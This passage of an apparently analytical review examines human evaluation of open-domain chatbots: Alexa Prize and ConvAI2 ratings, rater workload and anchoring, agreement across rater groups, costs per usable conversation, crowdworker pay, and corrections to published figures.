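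However, few customers rate both of the chatbots being compared. With nine chatbots assigned at random with equal probability, a customer who rates two conversations has about a 1 in 40 chance of rating a particular pair. The test also leaves out everyone who tried one chatbot and never returned, a group that may well include the people who liked it least. Amazon used the result as one of several inputs when comparing chatbots.

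### What users were reacting to

Some of the university teams studied the conversations. Researchers at Stanford AI Lab examined a sample from Chirpy Cardinal, the Stanford chatbot that came second in the third edition, looking at the part in which a neural network wrote the replies. They found that 53% of those replies contained an error, such as a repetition or a question the user had already answered, and that 22% of the users' utterances made no sense even to a human reader, because of background noise, other people talking and mistakes in speech recognition.

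Errors and complaints were only loosely related. Many users carried on politely after the chatbot made a mistake, and some corrected its factual errors. Others complained when it had made no obvious error, for example because they thought a question was too personal. Some also complained that it asked too many questions, as Hugging Face's chatbot did.

The Stanford team trained a program to predict which replies would annoy users. Human judges preferred the replies it selected to replies chosen at random, but the team had not yet built the program into the live chatbot.

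Customers also brought habits from using Alexa for other things. In *Let's Chat*, Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) analysed 8,650 conversations with one of the 2021 finalists. In 38.9% of them, the user gave the chatbot an "Alexa" command at least once, often after an unsatisfactory reply. The median user utterance was three words long. About a third of users' queries asked the chatbot for information or asked it to do something, such as sing, and these queries tended to go with higher ratings than social ones.

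Soper and colleagues suggest that users may prefer to treat computers as tools, or that this chatbot was better at answering such requests. Either explanation makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a chatbot could score well by being a good assistant in a competition meant to reward conversation.

### Live experiments

The large number of customers let teams run A/B tests, in which some users get one version of a program and the rest get another. Amazon built A/B testing into the software it gave teams from 2018. In principle, assigning users to versions at random solves the problem that different users have different standards, because the same mix of people uses each version.

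The largest gain came in a test of Athena, a chatbot from the University of California, Santa Cruz. Athena produced several possible replies at each turn and chose one. Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023), in *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, compared Athena's old hand-written rules for choosing a reply with a trained program.

| Version of Athena | Conversations | Average rating | Average turns | Median turns |
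|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3,502 | 3.64 | 15.02 | 10 |
| Trained program | 2,856 | 3.77 | 24.77 | 19 |

Detecting a difference of only 0.13 stars takes many conversations. If every conversation had a rating and the standard deviation was again 1.5, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.07. With 100 conversations per version, the margin would be about 0.4.

The increase in length is harder to interpret, although it looks more impressive. The trained program didn't operate until the chatbot's fourth turn, so Harrison and colleagues left out shorter conversations. For the new version, they counted only conversations in which the program had chosen at least one reply, while for the old version they counted those that used the hand-written rules throughout. The program is more likely to be used in a longer conversation, so this rule may have favoured long conversations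 for the new version only. The new version was probably better, but it may have lengthened conversations by fewer than ten turns.

An earlier test shows how a small experiment can mislead. In 2018 a team called Iris tried suggesting topics to suit each user. Across all users, the version with this feature averaged 3.33 and the version without it 3.46. Khatri and colleagues cite the ratings from returning users in support of personalisation: 360 of them gave an average of 4.02 with the feature, and 52 gave 2.80 without it. But new users, who were far more numerous, gave 3.22 with the feature and 3.65 without it. The returning users had also chosen to return, so the two groups of them may have differed to begin with.

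### Ratings from one edition to the next

Average ratings rose over the first three editions. All 15 chatbots in 2017 averaged 2.87 by the end of the semifinals. *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues) reports semifinal averages of 3.19 in 2018 and 3.47 in 2020. Customers talked to the chatbots for over 60,000 hours in the 2018 competition and over 240,000 hours in the third competition.

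Customers' expectations may also have changed over those years. To allow for this, Amazon kept the previous winner running with up-to-date information and sent it a small share of the customers. In 2018 every finalist scored higher than the 2017 winner, the best by more than 5%. The results were closer in 2020, when the five finalists' averages over one week in June ranged from 3.56 to 3.73 and the 2018 winner averaged 3.56. The new chatbots were probably better, but not by as much as the rise from 3.19 to 3.47.

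The best seven-day average rating later fell, from 3.71 at the end of the third edition's last feedback phase to 3.50 at the same stage of the fifth. Amazon reports that ratings were lower across the board in the fifth edition than in the fourth, even though the teams now had large language models, which let the chatbots discuss a wider range of topics. Amazon attributes the drop to higher expectations among the public, who had started using such models elsewhere.

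That is plausible, but the competition had changed in other ways. Customers now started a conversation by saying "Alexa, open Alexa Prize", and a team from Carnegie Mellon University found that people who asked for the chatbot by name were much less likely to leave early than people who used general phrases about chatting. Amazon also advertised the contest on devices with screens, and at one point these ads brought in almost half of the traffic. The larger models made replies slower, which annoyed users. The fall in ratings therefore doesn't show that the chatbots had become worse at conversation.

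In the fifth edition, the finals took place entirely on devices with screens, and teams could also win a new prize for scientific innovation, which judges assessed from papers and presentations. By 2025 the contest had switched to secure programming.

Outside researchers can't check most of these results. Amazon gave the competing teams their own conversations and ratings, but its published figures are often as vague as "hundreds of thousands" of ratings. The competition's rules barred the Stanford team from quoting real users, so it wrote representative examples. Harrison and colleagues released their trained program but withheld the annotated conversations behind it to protect users' privacy. Repeating their live test would also require Amazon to provide access to Alexa's customers.

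## The mental work of conversing and judging at once

For a chat of 4 to 6 turns, a ConvAI2 worker had to take in an invented profile, think of things to say that suited it, read and answer each reply, and remember enough of the earlier turns to notice if the chatbot contradicted itself. The worker then had to give the chat a single score from 1 to 4. An Alexa Prize customer had no character to play, but had to follow the conversation by ear, usually with no text to look back at.

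Deriu and colleagues say that live evaluation puts a "high cognitive strain" on people, but there is little evidence for this. If they are right, the problem is serious, because an overloaded rater would talk less sensibly and judge less carefully, and the chatbot's score would depend on both.

### The source of the claim

Deriu and colleagues support the claim with one citation, a 2015 article by Alexander Schmitt and Stefan Ultes of Ulm University. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), an earlier review with the same lead author, cites that article more modestly. There, Schmitt and Ultes "note" that rating adds to the demand on users, especially if they have to rate every exchange.

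Schmitt and Ultes's article was mainly about whether experts could rate a conversation in the user's place, so they measured how closely the experts' ratings matched the users'. The conversations were calls to a telephone service for bus information in Pittsburgh, not small talk.

*On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) describes the laboratory data. In 128 calls, 38 people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each of 2,897 exchanges, or about 23 times per call. The users' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the experts'. Every call started at 5 in both sets of ratings, which probably raised the correlation somewhat.

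Ultes and colleagues' objections to live rating are mostly practical. Callers would have to press a button or say the score, longer calls cost money, and most callers just want their information quickly. These are good reasons not to survey callers to a bus information line, but they aren't measurements of mental effort.

Someone who gives 23 ratings during a call is conversing and judging at once. ConvAI2's workers and Amazon's customers may have been forming a verdict as they talked, but they were asked for a score only when the conversation was over. If rating every exchange is the hardest part, both competitions avoided it. The method that Smith and colleagues tried, in which people mark each reply as it arrives, is much closer to the bus study.

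Raters can disagree even when they don't have to hold the conversation themselves. In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011) had three advanced students rate 200 recorded calls to an automated bus information line, exchange by exchange, with written guidelines. The students broadly agreed on which exchanges were better, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but all three gave different scores in 21% of exchanges.

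### What researchers have measured

A standard way to measure this kind of strain is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), a review of how researchers test programs such as booking assistants, lists it among the surveys researchers give to users afterwards.

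The largest relevant study shows that a demanding conversation can affect what people do next. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then make a choice. Some first answered easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. For others, the chatbot described four musicians in terms of one another (the second plays twice as many shows as the first, and so on) and told them to remember the details of the fourth.

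In Pilli and Nallur's study, people who had the harder conversation reported mental demand about one standard deviation higher than those who had the easier one. In two of the six choice problems, the chatbot's framing of the options also had a clearly stronger effect on them. Tired raters might likewise be more sensitive to the wording of a rating question. But the participants weren't rating the chatbot, and the harder conversation deliberately tested their memory, so chatting about pets is probably closer to the easier one.

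In *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), 12 people used two chatbot interfaces and gave the one built to reduce fatigue an average workload rating of 2.7 out of 7, against 5.4 for the other. The interface can therefore greatly affect how tiring a chat feels, but this study measured the work of using a chatbot, not of judging it. *Measuring stress and cognitive load effects on the perceived quality* describes a more direct experiment, a pilot in which researchers varied four participants' stress and mental load and then asked them to rate a dialogue system for crisis management.

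None of these studies measured the workload of people who talk to an open-domain chatbot in order to rate it. The claim of high cognitive strain therefore rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Researchers could test it directly and fairly simply by randomly assigning people to chat without rating, to chat and rate, or to read and rate, and giving everyone the same workload questionnaire.

Evidence about fatigue over a session is just as limited. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) had Mechanical Turk workers read 50 conversations and judge three chatbot replies to each. This took an average of 32 to 43 minutes, depending on the type of question. To the researchers' surprise, workers who finished faster than average seemed to agree with each other more than slower workers did in three of the four versions.

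But the faster groups were also larger, with 24 or 25 workers against 15 or 16. The consistency measure appears to describe the average of a whole group, which gets steadier as the group grows, as averages did in the Alexa Prize. On the ordinary rating scale, all 40 workers together had a consistency of 0.75 for readability. If speed made no difference, we would expect about 0.65 for 25 workers and 0.53 for 15 from group size alone. The actual figures were 0.61 for the faster group and 0.58 for the slower one, a smaller gap than expected, so there is no sign here that speed helped. In one of the other versions, the gap was wider than group size can explain.

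A follow-up by the same laboratory also reported that faster workers were more consistent, but two of its tables give opposite counts of fast and slow workers, so this finding is inconclusive.

### How the question changes the answer

Researchers know more about how the rating question affects the score. Santhanam and Shaikh gave each type of question to 40 workers, who judged each reply's readability and coherence (how well it fitted the conversation). For two of the four types, workers could give any number from 0 to 999 and saw a human reply with its score for reference.

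| Type of question | Consistency: readability | Consistency: coherence | Correlation between readability and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Free number, human reply always worth 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Free number, human reply with a computed score | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that free numbers work best because they gave the most consistent ratings. The last column gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. A reply can be readable but off the subject, and workers using the 1-to-6 scale rated readability and relevance almost independently. Workers who saw a reference score gave similar numbers for both. The researchers suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees.

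They and a colleague tested this the following year in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020). They had 77 workers rate replies using any numbers they chose, but showed only about half of them an anchor, the human reply with its score of 100. When both questions were on one screen, the anchor raised the average rating of the same replies from 59 to 73.

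The anchor also made workers more consistent. For readability, consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.92. This could be another case of reliability without validity, because raters who all start from 100 will agree more even if none of them judges the reply any better. Seeing a good human reply may instead have helped workers understand what they were looking for. Santhanam and colleagues always showed the human reply and the number together, so they couldn't tell which one had the effect.

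Putting each question on its own screen reduced the effect of the anchor to about 8 points. It also lowered consistency on coherence, which without an anchor was 0.15, compared with 0.76 when workers answered both questions together. Each of those groups had just 18 workers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but splitting up the questions clearly isn't a safe default.

Someone who rates several chatbots in a row may use the first as a standard for the rest, even if the researchers provide no anchor. Smith and colleagues warned of such order effects, and Deriu and colleagues list them among the known weaknesses of rating scales. Researchers usually guard against them by randomising the order of the chatbots for each rater. Each chatbot then comes first about equally often, so order makes single ratings noisier but shouldn't favour any chatbot on average.

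### Participants, outsiders and developers

If conversing seriously impairs people's judgement, people who only read and judge the conversations should do noticeably better. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) provide an indirect test in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*. They used 400 conversations of 30 turns each between students and four chatbots. The 46 students who took part rated the conversations, as did 8 outside students, 32 paid annotators and 3 chatbot developers, although the outside students and developers rated only some of them.

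Everyone answered the same eight questions, first by giving ratings from 1 to 5 and then by choosing between two conversations. The table gives the agreement on overall quality as Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Raters compared | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and outside students | 0.28 | 0.32 |
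| Participants and paid annotators | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Participants and developers | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Outside students and paid annotators | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Outside students and developers | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Paid annotators and developers | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Paid annotators with each other | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Agreement was low everywhere. On the 1-to-5 scale, the paid annotators agreed with each other (0.29) only slightly more than they agreed with the participants (0.23). The annotators only had to read and rate, so it is hard to believe that conversing ruins people's judgement. Most of the disagreement seems to come from people wanting different things from a conversation.

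The pairwise choices fit the strain argument better. On these choices, the annotators agreed with each other at 0.47 but with the participants at only 0.16. Participants chose at the end of a session, after two conversations and two rounds of ratings, when they may well have been tired. But the 0.47 comes from only 54 pairs of conversations.

As in the Alexa Prize, groups that disagree about individual conversations may still see the same differences between chatbots. To check this, Finch and colleagues measured the gap between each pair of chatbots in each group's scores, then compared those gaps across groups.

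Excluding the developers, the gaps in 1-to-5 ratings rarely differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations between groups. Pairwise choices varied more from group to group. This doesn't fit well with the theory that comparisons are safer because raters don't need to agree on what a 4 means. However, some of the difference may be noise, since most groups made about half as many choices as ratings, and the researchers had to use a different measure of effect size for each method.

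The three developers saw larger differences between the chatbots than anyone else. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to learn what ordinary people would think. They recommend outside raters for the more objective questions, such as whether a chatbot contradicted itself, because the outside students and the annotators produced the most similar results on those questions.

Recruitment also counts against the argument that chatting and rating at once strains people. Students readily signed up to chat with the bots and rate them, but several appeals for students to read and rate the same conversations drew only eight. Pay doesn't seem to explain the difference, since those eight apparently earned slightly more for the same set of judgements. Finch and colleagues think talking to a chatbot is more appealing than reading someone else's conversation.

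This doesn't show that live rating is easy, because a task can be both appealing and tiring. ConvAI2's volunteers were also willing to try the chatbots, but hardly any came back. Still, if live rating is a strain, it didn't put the students off, and reading and rating may be the duller job.

### Long questionnaires and long replies

Outside raters can also have too much to do. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, hired 124 crowd workers to read conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Each worker read ten conversations and answered 18 questions about each, on qualities ranging from accuracy to rapport. The median worker finished all ten in 23 minutes, which is less than eight seconds per answer, including reading time.

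After adjusting for how harshly each worker rated, Müller and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected real differences between conversations. For a single rater, the share was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for humanness. Averaging the scores of about five raters raised these to 0.69 and 0.41. They calculated that reaching 0.75, which they consider good, would take 7 raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness.

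The humanness figure may be unfairly low. Both speakers in these conversations were human, so the raters probably had little difference in humanness to find.

Many of the 18 answers were also redundant. Workers who liked a conversation tended to give it high marks for satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system again, a pattern known as a halo effect. ConvAI2's organisers had cut their questions to one for a similar reason. Müller and colleagues recommend asking a few stable questions and averaging the scores of several raters.

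Long replies give raters more to read. ConvAI2's chatbots wrote a line or two at a time, while current chatbots can answer one short message with several paragraphs. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how people cope with longer texts and gave the raters a workload survey based on NASA-TLX. Six physicians rated answers that doctors or one of two language models had written to patients' medical questions. They judged some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, rating up to six sentences from each of the latter.

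| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Effort (1–7) | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Judging sentence by sentence took nearly twice as long and felt like slightly more work, but the physicians found it less frustrating. They also agreed more about whether the answers were correct, but much less about relevance, which is hard to judge from one sentence. With only six raters, the evidence for the workload differences is weak at best.

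The most worrying result is that the doctors' answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged them whole but 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence. The longest answers, from the model Llama, scored 0.93 both ways. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for substance. If the same happens in conversations, a chatbot could gain points by writing more, especially with raters who are too busy or tired to check what it wrote.

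### Designing the rater's job

These results favour asking raters one question, or very few, for an overall verdict. Answering eighteen takes more work, and many of the answers repeat the same general impression. Another question is worth adding when raters can answer it independently of that impression, as with factual errors or contradictions.

A plain scale of 1 to 5 is a reasonable default. It held up best when Finch and colleagues changed the group of raters, and it needs no reference score that could pull raters towards the same number. If researchers show a reference, they should use the same one for every chatbot and shouldn't treat the extra agreement as proof of better judgement.

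No study here supports a particular limit on session length. Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate six answers again at the end of the study, but six were too few to show whether the physicians' judgement had changed. Until there is better evidence, short sessions are a sensible precaution. Researchers can also record each conversation's place in the session and how long the rating took. If the chatbots appear in random order, a steady fall in scores or message length towards the end of the session would point to fatigue.

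Whether the person chatting should also judge the conversation depends on what is being measured. Only the participant knows whether they enjoyed it, and they can give one rating at the end without interrupting the conversation. Outside readers are better suited to finding contradictions and factual errors, because they can reread the text and several of them can check the same conversation. They don't need to read every sentence of a long reply closely. In Bologna and colleagues' study, ratings based on three sentences per answer correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six, and took about as long as judging the whole answer.

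## What a usable conversation costs

Most of the budget for a live evaluation pays for people's time. A team has to work out how many minutes a conversation takes, what to pay per hour, how many conversations it wants for each chatbot, and what share of them will be usable.

Suppose a conversation takes 4 minutes and the rater earns $20 an hour. One conversation then costs 4/60 × $20, or about $1.33. If the team later discards some conversations, it has still paid for them, so the ones it keeps become more expensive:

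cost per usable conversation = c / (1 − d)

Here c is the cost of one conversation and d is the discard rate. If d is 0.5, the team pays for two conversations for each one it can use, so the cost of a usable conversation rises from $1.33 to $2.67. The cost rises faster as d grows. Discarding 20% of the conversations raises it by 25%, and discarding 80% multiplies it by five.

Collecting 100 usable conversations for each of five chatbots costs about $670 in wages if the team keeps every conversation and $1,330 if it discards half. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, 100 conversations per chatbot give a margin of error of about 0.28 points on the difference between two chatbots. Halving that margin takes 400 usable conversations per chatbot, which raises wages to about $2,670, or $5,330 if the team discards half.

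A team that can't afford to replace discarded conversations loses precision. If it collects 100 conversations per chatbot and discards half, the margin of error grows from 0.28 to 0.39.

The formula applies only if bad conversations cost as much as good ones. They cost less if they are shorter and the team pays by the minute. If they cost half as much, a discard rate of 0.5 raises the cost per usable conversation by 50% instead of 100%. A team can also refuse to pay for work it rejects, but then workers lose that pay even when the team rejects their work by mistake.

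### How long a conversation takes

Measured times range from just over two minutes to about eight, depending mainly on how much the raters had to write.

| Who chatted | Length of conversation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experts, three types of chatbot (Deriu and colleagues) | Not fixed | 136, 153 and 238 seconds |
| ConvAI2 volunteers (Deriu and colleagues) | At least 10 turns | About 4 minutes |
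| Mechanical Turk workers (Ji and colleagues) | At least 10 messages from the worker | 6.6 to 7.2 minutes |
| Students (Finch and colleagues) | About 30 messages in total | 8.1 minutes |

The experts' times are probably too low for planning a study with the public. There were only three experts, all from the researchers' own laboratory, and the times exclude their initial instructions. The 4 minutes for ConvAI2's volunteers exclude everyone who gave up early, so this is the time for a fairly complete conversation, not the average visit.

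Rating conversations also takes time. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch and colleagues timed outside raters on the students' conversations. Reading a conversation and rating it on eight qualities took a median of 2.8 minutes, about a third as long as holding it. Rating every chatbot message on the same qualities took 20 minutes.

At $20 an hour, collecting 400 of these conversations would cost about $1,080. Having outsiders rate each conversation as a whole would add about $370, and having them rate each message would add about $2,660. External rating therefore saves money only when the team already has conversations or can produce them without paying anyone to chat. Otherwise the team pays for both the chatting and the reading, while a participant who has just finished a conversation can answer one question about it in seconds.

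### Checking a claimed saving

Spot The Bot, a method from Deriu and colleagues, takes less time than live evaluation, but the saving is much smaller than the published comparison suggests. Chatbots talk to each other, and crowd workers read the conversations and judge whether each speaker is human.

For live evaluation, Deriu and colleagues assume 4 minutes per conversation and 100 conversations per chatbot, as in ConvAI2. That makes 400 minutes per chatbot and 2,000 for five chatbots, but they report 2,000 and 20,000. Even at 2,000 minutes per chatbot, five would take only 10,000. They may have calculated the total for five correctly, mistaken it for the time per chatbot, and multiplied it by ten because five chatbots make ten pairs.

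Their own footnote supports the lower figure. It gives 51 chatbots as the largest group for which Spot The Bot is still more efficient. By their count, Spot The Bot takes 16 minutes per pair of chatbots, so the two methods take equally long when

400n = 16 × n(n − 1)/2

where n is the number of chatbots. The solution is n = 51. If live evaluation took 2,000 minutes per chatbot, the answer would be 251.

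With the correction, live evaluation of five chatbots takes 2,000 minutes and Spot The Bot takes 160. That is about a 12-fold reduction in time, while the published totals imply a 125-fold reduction. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language technology, lists no correction to Deriu and colleagues' paper.

The estimate of 16 minutes per pair also looks too low. Deriu and colleagues base it on 40 annotations of 24 seconds each. In their experiments, however, they cut each conversation off at three lengths and had two workers judge each version, which makes six annotations per conversation. The 40 seems to come from a test of how many *conversations* per pair a stable ranking needs. One group of chatbots needed 33, and the other two groups needed more than 40.

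Judging 40 conversations in full takes 240 annotations, or 96 minutes per pair.

| Calculation | Live evaluation, five chatbots | Spot The Bot, five chatbots | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 20,000 minutes | 160 minutes | 125-fold |
| Live total corrected | 2,000 minutes | 160 minutes | 12-fold |
| All annotations counted as well | 2,000 minutes | 960 minutes | 2-fold |

Under the last line's assumptions, live evaluation is quicker than Spot The Bot once there are ten chatbots. Spot The Bot also no longer has its claimed advantage over ACUTE-EVAL, in which people compare two conversations side by side. Deriu and colleagues compare 16 minutes for Spot The Bot with about 30 for ACUTE-EVAL, but under these assumptions Spot The Bot would take 96 minutes, about three times as long as ACUTE-EVAL.

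A fair comparison should also allow for discarded data. If half the live conversations were unusable, live evaluation would take 4,000 minutes and Spot The Bot's saving would be about fourfold. Spot The Bot seems to need less screening, since its rankings stayed the same when the researchers removed every worker who identified fewer than 75% of the speakers correctly. On the other hand, ConvAI2's paid conversations lasted only 4 to 6 turns and may have taken less than 4 minutes, which would reduce the saving. Deriu and colleagues also didn't test whether 100 live conversations per chatbot give a more stable ranking than 40 conversations per pair, so we couldn't tell from even a correct count of minutes which method gives more information for the money.

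### How $25 per chatbot was possible

Ji and colleagues describe their live evaluation as low-cost. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.99 for a set of six conversations, and a full run with ten chatbots cost at most $250, or $25 per chatbot.

Workers in the first run earned about $1.48 an hour, based on the table's caption, which gives 6.68 minutes as the average time per conversation. A set of six conversations then took about 40 minutes. The text also mentions the time to complete a whole set, and if 6.68 minutes were that time, the pay would be about $8.90 an hour. The caption must be right, though, because workers had to send at least ten messages in each conversation. To finish a set in 6.68 minutes, they would have had to send a message, typically eight words long, every 7 seconds while also reading the chatbot's replies and answering seven rating questions per conversation.

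The $250 also seems slightly too low, even at that rate. Ji and colleagues' published totals appear to exclude the one conversation in each set with their deliberately bad chatbot, because the number of ratings they list for the ten real chatbots accounts for every conversation they kept in the first run. At five per set, the 1,525 conversations in that run would make 305 sets, which would cost $302. The same calculation gives $293 and $287 for the other two runs.

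One payment to each of the 249 workers would total $247, so the researchers may have overlooked workers who completed more than one set. They may also have refused some payments, since they warned workers in the instructions that they would reject obvious attempts to cheat, though they note that workers who failed the screening could still get paid. Either way, $250 leaves nothing for Mechanical Turk's commission.

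The wage affects the cost much more than these details do. The first run used about 204 hours of work, including the conversations with the bad chatbot and assuming they took as long as the others. At $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage in 2022, that would cost about $1,480. At $20 an hour, it would cost about $4,070, or $407 per chatbot.

These runs also show how many conversations a strict method can discard. Ji and colleagues kept 1,075 of the roughly 1,830 conversations workers held in the first run. If d counts both the conversations of workers who failed the screening and all conversations with the bad chatbot, it is 0.41. At $20 an hour, a conversation costs $2.23 and a usable one costs $3.79. In the second run, where more workers failed, d was 0.53 and a usable conversation would cost about $5.07.

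Workers who failed the screening, and whose conversations were discarded, spent slightly longer on each conversation than those who passed. In the first run, the averages were 7.04 and 6.53 minutes.

None of this weakens the evidence that the method gives a repeatable ranking. But other researchers can't expect to repeat the method for $25 per chatbot unless they also pay raters about $1.50 an hour.

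### What other studies pay

Twenty dollars an hour is a realistic rate to plan for now, though not a universal one. In 2022, *Don't Forget Your ABC's* aimed to pay that much to experienced raters hired through the annotation company SurgeHQ. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a study of programs that imitate customers, paid the same rate to people recruited through Prolific, a platform that finds research participants. They read customer-service conversations and judged whether the customer was a human or a bot.

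Researchers who pay per task can unintentionally miss their hourly pay target. Finch and colleagues based their rates on completion times from a small pilot. In the main study, rating a whole conversation took a median of 2.8 minutes and paid $0.60, or less than $13 an hour.

| Task | Payment | Typical time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six live conversations, Mechanical Turk (Ji and colleagues) | $0.99 | 40 minutes | $1.48 |
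| Six live conversations, students (Finch and colleagues) | $5 gift card | 48 minutes | $6.19 |
| Rating one conversation, SurgeHQ (Finch and colleagues) | $0.60 | 2.8 minutes | $12.81 |
| Comparing two conversations, SurgeHQ (Finch and colleagues) | $1.43 | 4.4 minutes | $19.72 |
| Reading and judging conversations, Prolific (*Beyond Cooperative Simulators*) | By the hour | – | $20 |

The students' $6.19 may be an overestimate, because their gift card also paid for rating the conversations and comparing them in pairs, while the 8.1 minutes may cover only the chatting. Finch and colleagues spent $333 on all 400 conversations, less than a third of what they would have spent at $20 an hour.

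Low pay may delay an evaluation. Before their main study, Finch and colleagues asked three groups of raters to read five conversations and label them in detail. They offered students and Mechanical Turk workers about $10 an hour and SurgeHQ's raters about $20. After two weeks, only the SurgeHQ group had finished. Too few students had taken part, and most of the Mechanical Turk workers had failed the training. The researchers acknowledge that pay might explain the difference, but SurgeHQ had also picked its raters for their good work on earlier projects, so the trial can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of experience.

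Better pay might also reduce the discard rate, but rarely by enough to cover its own cost. If the wage doubles, the share of usable conversations must also double to keep the cost per usable conversation the same, which is impossible for a team that already keeps 60%. The stronger practical reasons to pay more are that the work gets done sooner and fewer careless ratings get past screening. The formula includes neither benefit. Fairness to the workers is also reason enough to pay more.

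Even studies that pay well need to plan for more raters and conversations than they will end up using. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* excluded 4 of its 20 readers because they hadn't finished or had failed to recognise an obvious bot. If all 20 received full pay, each usable hour cost $25. In another part of the study, 36 people chatted with customer-service programs. The instructions asked each person for ten chats of about 5 minutes, or 360 in total, but the study collected 239 completed chats.

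### Free conversations

Volunteers and customers are unpaid, but their ratings may go unused. ConvAI2's organisers excluded the volunteers' ratings from the result, so the discard rate for choosing a winner was 100%. Assuming 4 minutes per conversation and pay of $20 an hour, the 1,209 volunteer conversations would have cost about $1,600, and the 600 paid conversations that decided the competition would cost about $800.

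Amazon saved far more. At $20 an hour, its customers' conversations would have cost over $800,000 in 2017 and over $4.8 million in the third competition. Even a single experiment can be too expensive for a university team without such customers. At the same rate and 4 minutes each, the 6,358 conversations in the Athena test would cost about $8,500 in wages, before any were discarded.

Amazon still had other expenses, such as prize money, advertising, annotation, and building and running the service that connected customers to the chatbots. Most of these costs don't rise with each extra conversation, so Amazon could afford to collect ratings from only some customers. A university team that paid for every conversation and got ratings for half would pay twice as much per rating, just as if it had discarded the unrated half.

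## Deciding which conversations to throw away

ConvAI2's organisers collected 1,209 conversations from volunteers but used none of them to choose the winner. Later papers have described this decision in conflicting ways.

### What ConvAI2 rejected

Many of the volunteers' conversations were senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions. Dinan and colleagues had no systematic way to pick these out, so they chose to "discount the results from the wild evaluation altogether" and kept the Mechanical Turk ratings.

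Filtering was hard because simple rules can miss spam that any reader would recognize. In one conversation, a volunteer typed little but "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5. The chatbot said only "Bye.", "OK." and, in answer to a stray "Yo", "What video games?" A sensible exchange about dogs earned a 4. Both conversations have ten messages, neither contains an offensive word, and the spam has the higher score.

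The organisers could have had people read all 1,209 conversations. Finch and colleagues' raters needed 2.8 minutes to read and rate a conversation much longer than most of these, and at that rate the reading would take about 56 hours. Deciding what the readers should reject is harder. If organisers can see the scores when they judge case by case which ratings count, they may change the winner without meaning to.

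Rejecting all the volunteers' ratings avoided that risk, but it also removed the evidence closest to ordinary use. The organisers' report doesn't give the volunteers' scores for each finalist, so readers can't tell from it whether the volunteers would have picked a different winner. The organisers did publish the conversations, so other researchers can check.

### Where "half" came from

In Spot The Bot, Deriu and colleagues write that half of ConvAI2's conversations between humans and chatbots "were discarded due to their low quality". They cite the organisers' report, but neither version of it contains that figure, and no obvious way of counting gives a half. The organisers rejected all of the volunteers' conversations, which made up about two thirds of the volunteer and Mechanical Turk conversations combined, or about a quarter if those from Toloka are included.

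The likely source is a count of short conversations that the organisers published in 2020.

| | Conversations | More than three turns | Three turns or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, 2018 | 1,209 | 537 (44%) | 672 (56%) |
| Toloka workers, 2018 | 3,197 | 1,696 (53%) | 1,501 (47%) |
| Both groups, 2018 | 4,406 | 2,233 (51%) | 2,173 (49%) |
| Volunteers, 2017 | 4,750 | 2,640 (56%) | 2,110 (44%) |

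The organisers said that only half of the conversations were long enough, and warned other researchers to expect up to 50% of such data to be unusable. A reader could easily conclude from this that half were discarded.

Deriu and colleagues' reference list also suggests a mix-up. It contains the organisers' report twice, with identical details, and the claim about discarded conversations cites the second entry. That entry may have been meant for the organisers' separate paper on the volunteer and Toloka conversations, which appeared in the same book. This is a guess, but it would explain both the duplicate and the missing figure.

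Ji and colleagues make the opposite mistake when they write that ConvAI2's live evaluation results "have been discarded". The Mechanical Turk workers also talked to the chatbots live, and their ratings counted.

### Short conversations and minimum lengths

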